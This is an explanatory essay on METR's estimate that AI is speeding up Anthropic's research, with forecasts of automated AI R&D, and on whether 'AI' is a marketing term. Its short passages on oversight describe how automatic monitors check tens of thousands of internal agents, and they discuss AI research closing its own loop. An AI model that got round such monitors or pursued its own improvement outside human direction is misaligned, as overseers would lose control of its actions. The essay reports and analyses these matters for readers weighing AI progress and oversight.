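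Those models also explain most of the difference between METR's figure and Anthropic's. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR got a higher number because it added the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The September card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put it at 1.5 or more. The figures 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 don't establish a trend, because the first is a minimum and the later estimates used more data, but all three indicate some acceleration.

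The speed-up may be limited to tasks that are easy to check. The index covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and METR doesn't know how far its finding extends to messier work. Epoch AI found an acceleration across several measures after 2024, coinciding with the arrival of reasoning models, but it likewise warns that this may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check.

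Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's don't always match. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's contains more programming and agent tasks, while hard mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's. He would watch Anthropic's more closely, because programming skill matters more for starting a feedback loop. If he is right, Anthropic's index is a better guide to whether Claude can help build its successor than to how much more useful it has become in other work, such as law.

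### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR could "confidently" rule out one rival explanation, faster growth in the computing power used for training, according to NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Computing power kept growing, but METR argues that its growth didn't speed up enough to explain the faster progress.

Its tentative guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and that other causes played a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic's rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, and 80% of that 0.9 increase is 0.72. Without that 0.72, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.18 times its old rate, so AI's additional help makes progress roughly 1.6 times (1.9/1.18) as fast as it would otherwise be. The same calculation gives 1.3 if we start from the 1.4 that METR got with other developers included.

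Neither result counts the help that Anthropic's researchers already had from AI before October 2025, because that help is part of the old rate. Both results also depend on the 80% share, which nobody measured directly. There was no comparison company with the same chips and staff but without Claude, so METR had to estimate the share from interviews, surveys and internal records.

The timing of the assessment may also make some readers suspicious. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, and investors would probably like to hear that its product is improving twice as fast. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to models and let it use them for free. According to thezvi, the METR team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which is some reason to believe the result.

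### What Anthropic removed

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. METR kept the right to state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and identify findings that depended on the redacted material. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

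Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in the post that ETV Bharat carried. He accepted that it makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would give rivals a "roadmap" for accelerating. He also said Anthropic planned to publish, within weeks, its own analysis of its rate of progress, including how it stood against its own safety rules.

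His argument is reasonable. If the missing pages describe a way to double the speed of AI research, publishing them would spread what METR is worried about. But it also means that the more alarming the evidence is, the less of it outsiders will see. METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that even researchers on both sides who had read it were unsure how to fit it together.

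METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. The redactions weaken this forecast most, because Anthropic removed the analysis behind it. METR also changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it got more information, and says it isn't confident in its conclusion. The forecast therefore deserves less weight than the benchmark results.

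### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

The version METR read in private was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

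With this much uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because a company that sets itself a threshold has to decide whether it has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July were low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment that thezvi quotes, saying that on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, the company had already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

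This was METR's second disagreement with Anthropic in a year. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its case. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample, wording and coarse questions. METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it, and by November it had found an example of such acceleration.

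### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes the scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises.

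In August, Claude led 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February, and was at least a collaborator in more than 90%. It hadn't reached AL5 in any area.

A simple calculation suggests that the 26% can't be the main source of the acceleration. If the index measures shares of the time that research used to take, and Claude does its 26% instantly, the other 74% still has to happen, so research becomes at most 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. That is less than the 1.6 worked out above, even with the very generous assumption that Claude's share takes no time. The rest would have to come from Claude helping people with work they still lead. That fits what employees told METR, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

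Anthropic acknowledges that laboratories have no standard way to measure what the index measures, and that having AI systems evaluate work produced by AI is risky. AI's share of the work is also different from its share of the progress. A team could give AI a quarter of its tasks, all of them cleaning data and drawing graphs, and still come up with the important ideas itself.

Supervision is also changing as the number of agents grows. About 30,000 ran at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, too many for a research team to watch, and people don't read most of what they do. An automatic monitor checks the agents' actions before they are carried out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system reviews their activity later and sends about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. When Anthropic and METR say humans are in control, they mean that people choose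 the goals, judge the results and investigate what the monitors flag.

### Why staff think they are twelve times faster

Anthropic's employees give much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

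METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered them with little effort. Even careful answers would be hard to trust. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed that it had made them faster. The slowdown itself is out of date, because the tools of early 2025 were much worse than today's, but people probably still have difficulty judging their own speed.

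But even if an employee is right about being twelve times faster, the laboratory could gain far less. Suppose an experiment used to take two days of programming and three days of waiting for chips to run it. Programming twelve times faster cuts the two days to a sixth of a day, so the whole experiment takes about 3.2 days instead of five, which is about 1.6 times as fast.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter test for such claims. A fourfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to have every technical employee work four times as fast without it, including in meetings and when thinking. The essay says Mythos is very unlikely to meet this standard. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimates that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic had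 sped up by a factor of about 1.4 by the start of 2026 and 1.6 soon afterwards.

Anthropic thinks the figure of eight times as much code exaggerates its gains. But Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, concluded in a July note that if the extra code is as good and as concise as the old code, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output (Kwa, 2026).

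A simplified model shows how an estimate like this works. Let

research output = code^a × other work^(1−a)

where a, between 0 and 1, is how much code matters to research. If other work stays the same and the amount of code rises eightfold, output rises by a factor of 8^a. With a equal to one-third, output exactly doubles. With a equal to one-fifth, it rises by about 50%. If half of the new code is padding, the true increase in code is fourfold, and with a equal to one-third output rises by about 60%.

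So the answer depends heavily on the quality of the code, and Anthropic's warning about line counts suggests Kwa's assumption is too generous. Kwa says others at METR disagree with his conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

The figures in circulation look contradictory mainly because they measure different things:

| Figure | Source | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
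| 12 times | Anthropic staff polls | A person's own work with AI and without it |
| 8 times | Anthropic | Code merged per day in the second quarter of 2026 and in earlier years |
| More than 2 times | Kwa | A researcher's effective output with coding agents and without them |
| 1.9 times | METR | Anthropic's progress on benchmarks since October 2025 and before |
| Less than 2 times | Anthropic, August 2026 | The company's research speed with AI and without it |
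| 1.6 times | *My picture of the present in AI* | Speed of research engineering with AI and without it |
| 1.4 times | METR, with other developers included | Progress on benchmarks since October 2025 and before |

The higher figures are for code or individual people, and the lower ones are for whole laboratories or the models they produce. We should expect this if AI is very good at some parts of research and the other parts now take up most of the time.

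### Engineering without a good paper

AI still has difficulty with parts of research, including interpreting results and judging whether they are worth having. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) took research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers whose work the questions came from rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

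Two case studies can't establish a general rate of failure, and people may be harsh judges of a machine's attempt at their own question. But the experiment tests something that benchmarks usually leave out because the answers can't be graded automatically. Its results also agree with what METR heard at Anthropic. An agent that can do a project's engineering saves a good researcher weeks of work, but that doesn't mean it could have done the project without the researcher.

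The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in his essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, read the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat while other measures of AI rose. The essay appeared in September, before METR published anything about Anthropic's unreleased models. Flat scores on research tasks are compatible with a doubling on well-specified tasks, because the two kinds of task test different abilities. But the flat scores would be hard to reconcile with AI having taken over research in general.

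### Weak and strong recursion

In *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball distinguishes between weak and strong recursion. Almost any useful technology helps to make more of itself, which is weak recursion. Iron tools, for example, help people mine ore and build furnaces, but nobody expects this to make iron production grow explosively. Strong recursion requires much more. One precise test for it is Cunningham and colleagues' condition that AI progress keeps accelerating without more staff or chips from outside.

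A loop that falls short of this can still be powerful. Suppose every 1% of improvement in AI leads, through faster research, to a further k% of improvement. That produces another k² %, and so on, for a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

provided that k is less than 1.

| k | Total after the original improvement and three rounds of feedback | Total in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
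| 0.6 | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 0.9 | 3.4% | 10% |
| 1.1 | 4.6% | No limit |

At k = 0.6, the loop makes every outside contribution worth two and a half times as much, but progress still depends on those contributions. At k = 1.1, progress can continue without them. After three rounds, though, someone with rough measurements could easily mistake 0.9 for 1.1. METR's estimate of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, covers a single year at one company, so we can't use it to determine whether Anthropic's k is above or below 1.

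Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated in July that the feedback in AI research was still too weak to sustain an acceleration (9% per index point, when 15% was needed). A faster pace at Anthropic is compatible with their estimate, because they looked at how much each improvement helps with the next one, while METR measured how quickly the improvements arrived.

Outside inputs also kept growing, as the sceptics cited in *Iron Makes Iron* had pointed out. METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but running agents also takes chips. Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, estimated that AI companies can devote something like 10,000 times as much computing power to using their own models as the public has. That figure is clearly rough, but if 30,000 agents are part of the reason for faster progress, so are the machines that run them. Nobody has shown that the acceleration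 would continue if Anthropic stopped buying more machines.

The evidence therefore shows weak recursion and assisted acceleration at one leading laboratory. AI very probably speeds up Anthropic's research, and that research produces better AI. The evidence doesn't show a closed loop, because people still choose the goals, lead most of the work and make the most important contributions to training. It is unclear whether the acceleration can sustain itself, but it could do so while people were still involved. The final stage in Anthropic's timeline of its development is "Closing the loop", dated "20XX?"

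### From 26% to full automation

Zvi Mowshowitz writes that METR's report led many readers to expect earlier dates. He mentions that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz changed his own view only slightly, because he had already expected something like METR's result.

Todd extrapolated the trend in Anthropic's automation data. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, and the research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. He notes that other methods give similar dates.

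Two readings of the index are a weak basis for a forecast, because they fit curves that give quite different results. Claude's share rose by at least 25 percentage points in six months. If it keeps rising by 25 points every six months, it will reach 51% in February 2027, 76% in August and 100% in early 2028. Many technologies instead follow an S-shaped curve, in which the odds (the share done divided by the share not done) grow by a constant factor over equal periods. The rise from 1% to 26% multiplied the odds by about 35, and another such increase would take the share to 92% by February 2027.

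Progress could also stall. A laboratory will naturally hand over the easy tasks first, so a fast start may partly reflect how many easy tasks there were. Leading a task at AL4 is also one level short of doing it alone. If that last level requires good judgement about which experiments are worth running, we can learn very little about it from the trend so far.

Mowshowitz considers METR's finding several months ahead of the schedule in AI 2027. The comparison is loose because the scenario's fourfold speed-up by early 2027 applies to the pace at which algorithms improve, whereas METR's figure is for overall progress on an index that also reflects growth in computing power. The AI Futures team updates its forecasts separately from the scenario. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, from April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead assumed that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5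 months. At that rate, tasks become six to eight times as long in a year.

According to The Indian Express, OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its target of a model that can advance research on deep learning and alignment by March 2028. OpenAI could meet that target while its researchers still do a large part of the work.

### Forecasts of 2028 and 2050

Forecasts of general AI are spread over more than twenty years, and much of the spread comes from what people are forecasting.

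In July 2026, the community forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weak version has to hold a convincing conversation, do well in a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game, among other things. The strong version has to pass a longer and more hostile conversation test and also control a robot well enough to assemble a model car. The dates are four years apart because the two questions define general AI differently, as both forecasts come from the same site and much the same kind of forecaster.

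In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an even harder milestone, AGI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, including lawyers, therapists and head teachers as well as programmers. The median expert gave 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of past predictions, gave 2047.

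| Forecast | Made | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | 2026 | AI does nearly all of Anthropic's AI research | Plausibly the end of 2027 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI passes a set of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | General AI passes harder tests, including robotics | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

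The last date, 2050, is the year by which the panel gave AGI a 50% chance, assuming that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The panel's median estimate for that condition was 80%, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (half of 80%). Quoting 2050 as the year by which the panel thinks AGI is more likely than not therefore overstates its confidence.

Definitions don't fully explain why the forecasts differ, since some of the panel surely disagree with Mowshowitz and expect AI progress to slow down. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Its survey and the Metaculus figures predate METR's report, so neither reflects it.

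But a forecaster could accept every number in that report and still keep a forecast of 2050. METR found faster progress on well-specified tasks at one company, while the panel's question covers every mainly non-physical occupation, most of which involve work that nobody knows how to grade. Anthropic could automate nearly all of its research by 2028 without having a model that does a head teacher's job well.

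## Whether "AI" is a marketing term, and what follows if it is

Forecasters disagree about when general AI will arrive partly because they define it differently. Some critics see a more basic problem in the term "artificial intelligence" itself, which they say does more to sell products than to describe them. If they are right, the debate about the near-term form of AI might seem to be about a marketing term.

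### A name for a grant application

The term "artificial intelligence" comes from a funding proposal. In early 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy approached the Rockefeller Foundation about a summer seminar at Dartmouth College. According to the encyclopedia article *Dartmouth workshop*, a foundation official wasn't sure that money would be available for such a visionary project. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) said they would try to make machines use language, form concepts, solve "problems now reserved for humans, and improve themselves". The idea of a general, self-improving system is therefore as old as the name, but it was a research programme, and nobody had such a machine to sell.

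McCarthy later explained the choice in a book review, excerpted in *John McCarthy and the 'AI' schism from 'cybernetics'* (2024). One reason was "to escape association with 'cybernetics'", the study of control and communication through feedback, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener had founded. McCarthy thought the field's concentration on analogue feedback was misguided, and he didn't want to have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. *What's in a name?* (Mishra, 2024) adds that Wiener was possessive about his ideas and that McCarthy feared Wiener would dominate the meeting.

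Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, has said that McCarthy also wanted a phrase that would attract grants. That is plausible, given where the phrase first appeared. Choosing a name to set his work apart from a rival field was also a kind of branding, so the critics have a point about the history. But we can learn almost nothing from McCarthy's motives in 1955 about what machines can do today.

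### The modern charge

In February 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, published *Keep your AI claims in check*, a blog post by Michael Atleson, a staff lawyer. He called AI an ambiguous term with many possible definitions, then added, "One thing is for sure: it's a marketing term" (quoted in Cooley's *FTC warns to keep your AI claims in check*). But he also wrote that the term often refers to tools that use computation for tasks such as making predictions and decisions.

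Whittaker also calls AI a marketing term rather than a technical one. She argues that the recent boom owes less to new ideas than to the data and computing power a few companies accumulated through surveillance advertising. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further in *The AI Con* (2025), denying that "AI" refers to any coherent set of technologies. They say people use the term when they stand to profit from making others think a product resembles a human mind.

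These critics make at least three claims: that the word "AI" covers different things, that sellers use it to exaggerate what their products can do, and that talk of superintelligence, even in warnings, benefits the companies building the technology. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the other two.

### One word for unlike things

"AI" can mean systems as different as a feed ranker, a weather model and an agent that writes code. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to a world in which "vehicle" is the only word for any form of transport. People there argue furiously about whether vehicles harm the environment, without noticing that some of them mean bicycles and others mean lorries.

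The best reply is that broad words are often useful. "Medicine" covers both aspirin and heart surgery, and this rarely confuses patients. The systems called AI also have more in common than their uses suggest. X, for example, built a feed ranker on a language model's design. A broad word does harm mainly when people treat evidence about one system as evidence about another. A company selling software that scores job applicants gains credibility from Claude's success at programming, although that success is no evidence that the software can pick a good nurse.

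Lawmakers have deliberately chosen broad definitions of AI. The revised 2023 definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses nearly the same words. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains that the US definition, which dates from January 2021, covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives set by people.

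The AI Act also has a separate category, the general-purpose AI model, for models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. On a plain reading, the definitions apply like this:

| System | US definition of AI | OECD and EU "AI system" | EU "general-purpose AI model" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed sorted by date | No | No | No |
| Feed ranker trained on clicks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ad writer built on a language model | Probably | Yes | The underlying model is |
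| Agent that does AI research | Yes | Yes | The underlying model is |

The ad writer gets a "probably" because the US definition doesn't mention content, although a language model does produce text by predicting tokens.

The law therefore can't settle which kind of system is the real AI. It is correct in law to say both that AI already runs people's feeds and that AI is starting to do AI research. Statistics about "AI" have the same ambiguity. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI. We can't tell from that figure whether they were worried about feeds, chatbots or machines that build their successors, which would call for different guardrails.

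The European drafters needed a second term as soon as they wanted special rules for general models. That supports the critics' complaint that "AI" alone is too coarse, but it also shows that a more specific term can fix the problem.

### False claims and their penalties

There is strong evidence that companies oversell AI, because regulators have caught some doing it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced its first two settlements over false AI claims in March 2024. Delphia, an investment adviser, said it used AI to analyse clients' data, such as their spending and social media activity, and pick investments. The SEC found that it had never built this. It also found that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Both companies settled without admitting or denying the findings.

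| Company | Regulator and date | The claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | SEC, March 2024 | AI used clients' data to invest | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions | SEC, March 2024 | First regulated AI financial adviser | $175,000 |
| DoNotPay | FTC, September 2024 | A "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | $193,000 |
| accessiBe | FTC, January 2025 | An AI tool could make any website meet accessibility standards | $1 million |
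| Presto Automation | SEC, January 2025 | AI took restaurant orders without human help | No fine |
| Workado | FTC, April 2025 | Its detector spotted AI-written text with 98% accuracy | No fine, but it must have evidence for future claims |

According to the FTC, an independent test found that Workado's detector was right only 53% of the time on ordinary writing, barely better than chance.

In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They said he had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI made customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere made them by hand. The SEC also sued him.

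Fines of this size may not deter much. A seller who cares only about money will stop making a false claim if

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > extra profit from the claim

If the claim brings in $1 million and one seller in ten pays a penalty, the penalty has to exceed $10 million to deter sellers. The prospect of prison changes the calculation, but prosecutors need evidence of deliberate fraud.

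These cases show that some companies oversell AI, but not how many, because regulators choose whom to pursue. They are also evidence that the term "AI" means something. Prosecutors can call Saniger's alleged claim false only because software completing a purchase differs from a person doing it. In its 2023 post, the FTC likewise told advertisers to check whether their product used AI at all, which would make little sense if the term had no meaning.

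Regulators also can't easily punish the grandest claims. They can test whether a detector is 98% accurate, but a chief executive's prediction of superintelligence by 2030 is an opinion about the future.

The FTC has also become less willing to restrict some AI tools. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, a writing assistant, for offering a tool that could produce detailed fake customer reviews. It objected because the tool worked, not because Rytr exaggerated what AI can do. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, partly because it considered the order an undue burden on AI innovation.

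### Who gains from talk of superintelligence

Bender and Hanna argue that people who promise AI will save the world and people who warn it will end the world are making the same sales pitch, because both tell the public that the product is enormously powerful. Modestino made a similar argument in *Dumb Skynet*.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 gives them some material. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It commits the companies to four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

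1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The commitments are voluntary. The monitoring clause lists cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack systems in unintended ways. It doesn't mention engagement tuning, although Mark Zuckerberg signed for a company that earns nearly all its money from advertising. A critic could fairly say that executives who warn about frontier models were able to promise controls on those models without facing scrutiny of their feeds.

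On the other hand, talk of catastrophe is an odd way to avoid regulation. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its commitments into law. Some of the best-known warnings also come from people who gain little by them. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

The critics' argument does give us a reason to discount what companies say. If a company would warn about superintelligence whether or not it was coming, the warning is no evidence either way. We would need other evidence, such as METR's measurements of Anthropic's models, which don't depend on an executive's sincerity.

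### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

The strongest example of AI terminology as marketing now comes from a government. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly, a week before the accord, that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". On the day of the accord, he signed Executive Order 14434, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents.

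Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes the change as a rebrand that borrows a term researchers already used for something else. Superintelligence normally means a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every intellectual domain, but the order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. The order opens by praising the extraordinary abilities of "frontier systems", though its definition also covers a ranker that predicts whether someone will like a photo of a dog. The accord, signed the same day under the same name, covers only frontier models.

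The order has little legal force outside the government. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), it changes no statute, imposes no duties on private parties and contains no penalties. But it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. If Congress adopted a new definition, that could change which products existing laws cover. In October Trump wrote that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY".

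Agencies have mostly complied. According to 72news.ru's *Трамп решил сделать термин «суперинтеллект» обязательным* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in *The Atlantic*, the departments of Energy, Labor and Homeland Security rewrote their websites, though traces of the old name remain. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI became SpaceXSI. Trump still sometimes says "AI".

After the November midterm elections, Trump announced that SEC chairman Paul Atkins would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably need a formal process that weighs costs against benefits, and that companies could challenge it as compelled speech. 72news.ru mentions a 2015 appeals court ruling that the SEC couldn't force companies to use certain wording.

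The SEC has at least adopted the term "super intelligence" itself. Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that on 3 December the agency's chief accountant published a statement on the "Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting". In 2024 the SEC fined two firms for exaggerating their AI. If it required firms to use the new term, one that used modest software to sort invoices might have to tell investors that it used super intelligence.

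### From the label to the machine, and back

Even if "AI" is a marketing label, it doesn't follow that the capability is not real. Trump's order renamed thousands of systems in one evening, largely to improve their image, and no system became better or worse at anything. The inference would also have failed in 1955. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who attended the Dartmouth workshop, preferred to call their field "complex information processing". If that dull name had won, the language models of 2026 could still have written the same code.

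A label can still be evidence, depending on who uses it. Suppose that half of the products in some market work and half don't. The chance that a product labelled "AI" works depends on how often each kind of seller uses the label:

| Working products with the label | Failing products with the label | Chance that a labelled product works |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 60% | 90% | 40% |

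If everyone uses the "AI" label, a buyer learns nothing from it. If penalties deter most of the false claims, as in the middle row, the label becomes useful. In the bottom row, sellers of bad products use the label more than other sellers do, so it is a mild warning, though two in five labelled products still work.

A direct test is stronger evidence than the "AI" label. If working products pass a trial 90% of the time and failing ones pass 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability that a product works from 40% to 86%. Critics of AI marketing are therefore right to ask for tests, and they should accept the results when a product passes.

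The capability is real, but the labels can still be dishonest. In the 1920s "radium" was a fashionable word, and some products sold under it contained none. Radithor, a tonic, contained plenty. Its label was accurate about the radium but made false claims about the health benefits, and the tonic killed the industrialist Eben Byers in 1932.

AI products can be misleading in the same way. Presto's drive-through system used speech recognition, but the SEC found that people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. Anthropic's models may be improving almost twice as fast as before, but that doesn't justify calling a feed ranker superintelligent or selling a hospital a scheduler that nobody has tried on a real operating list.
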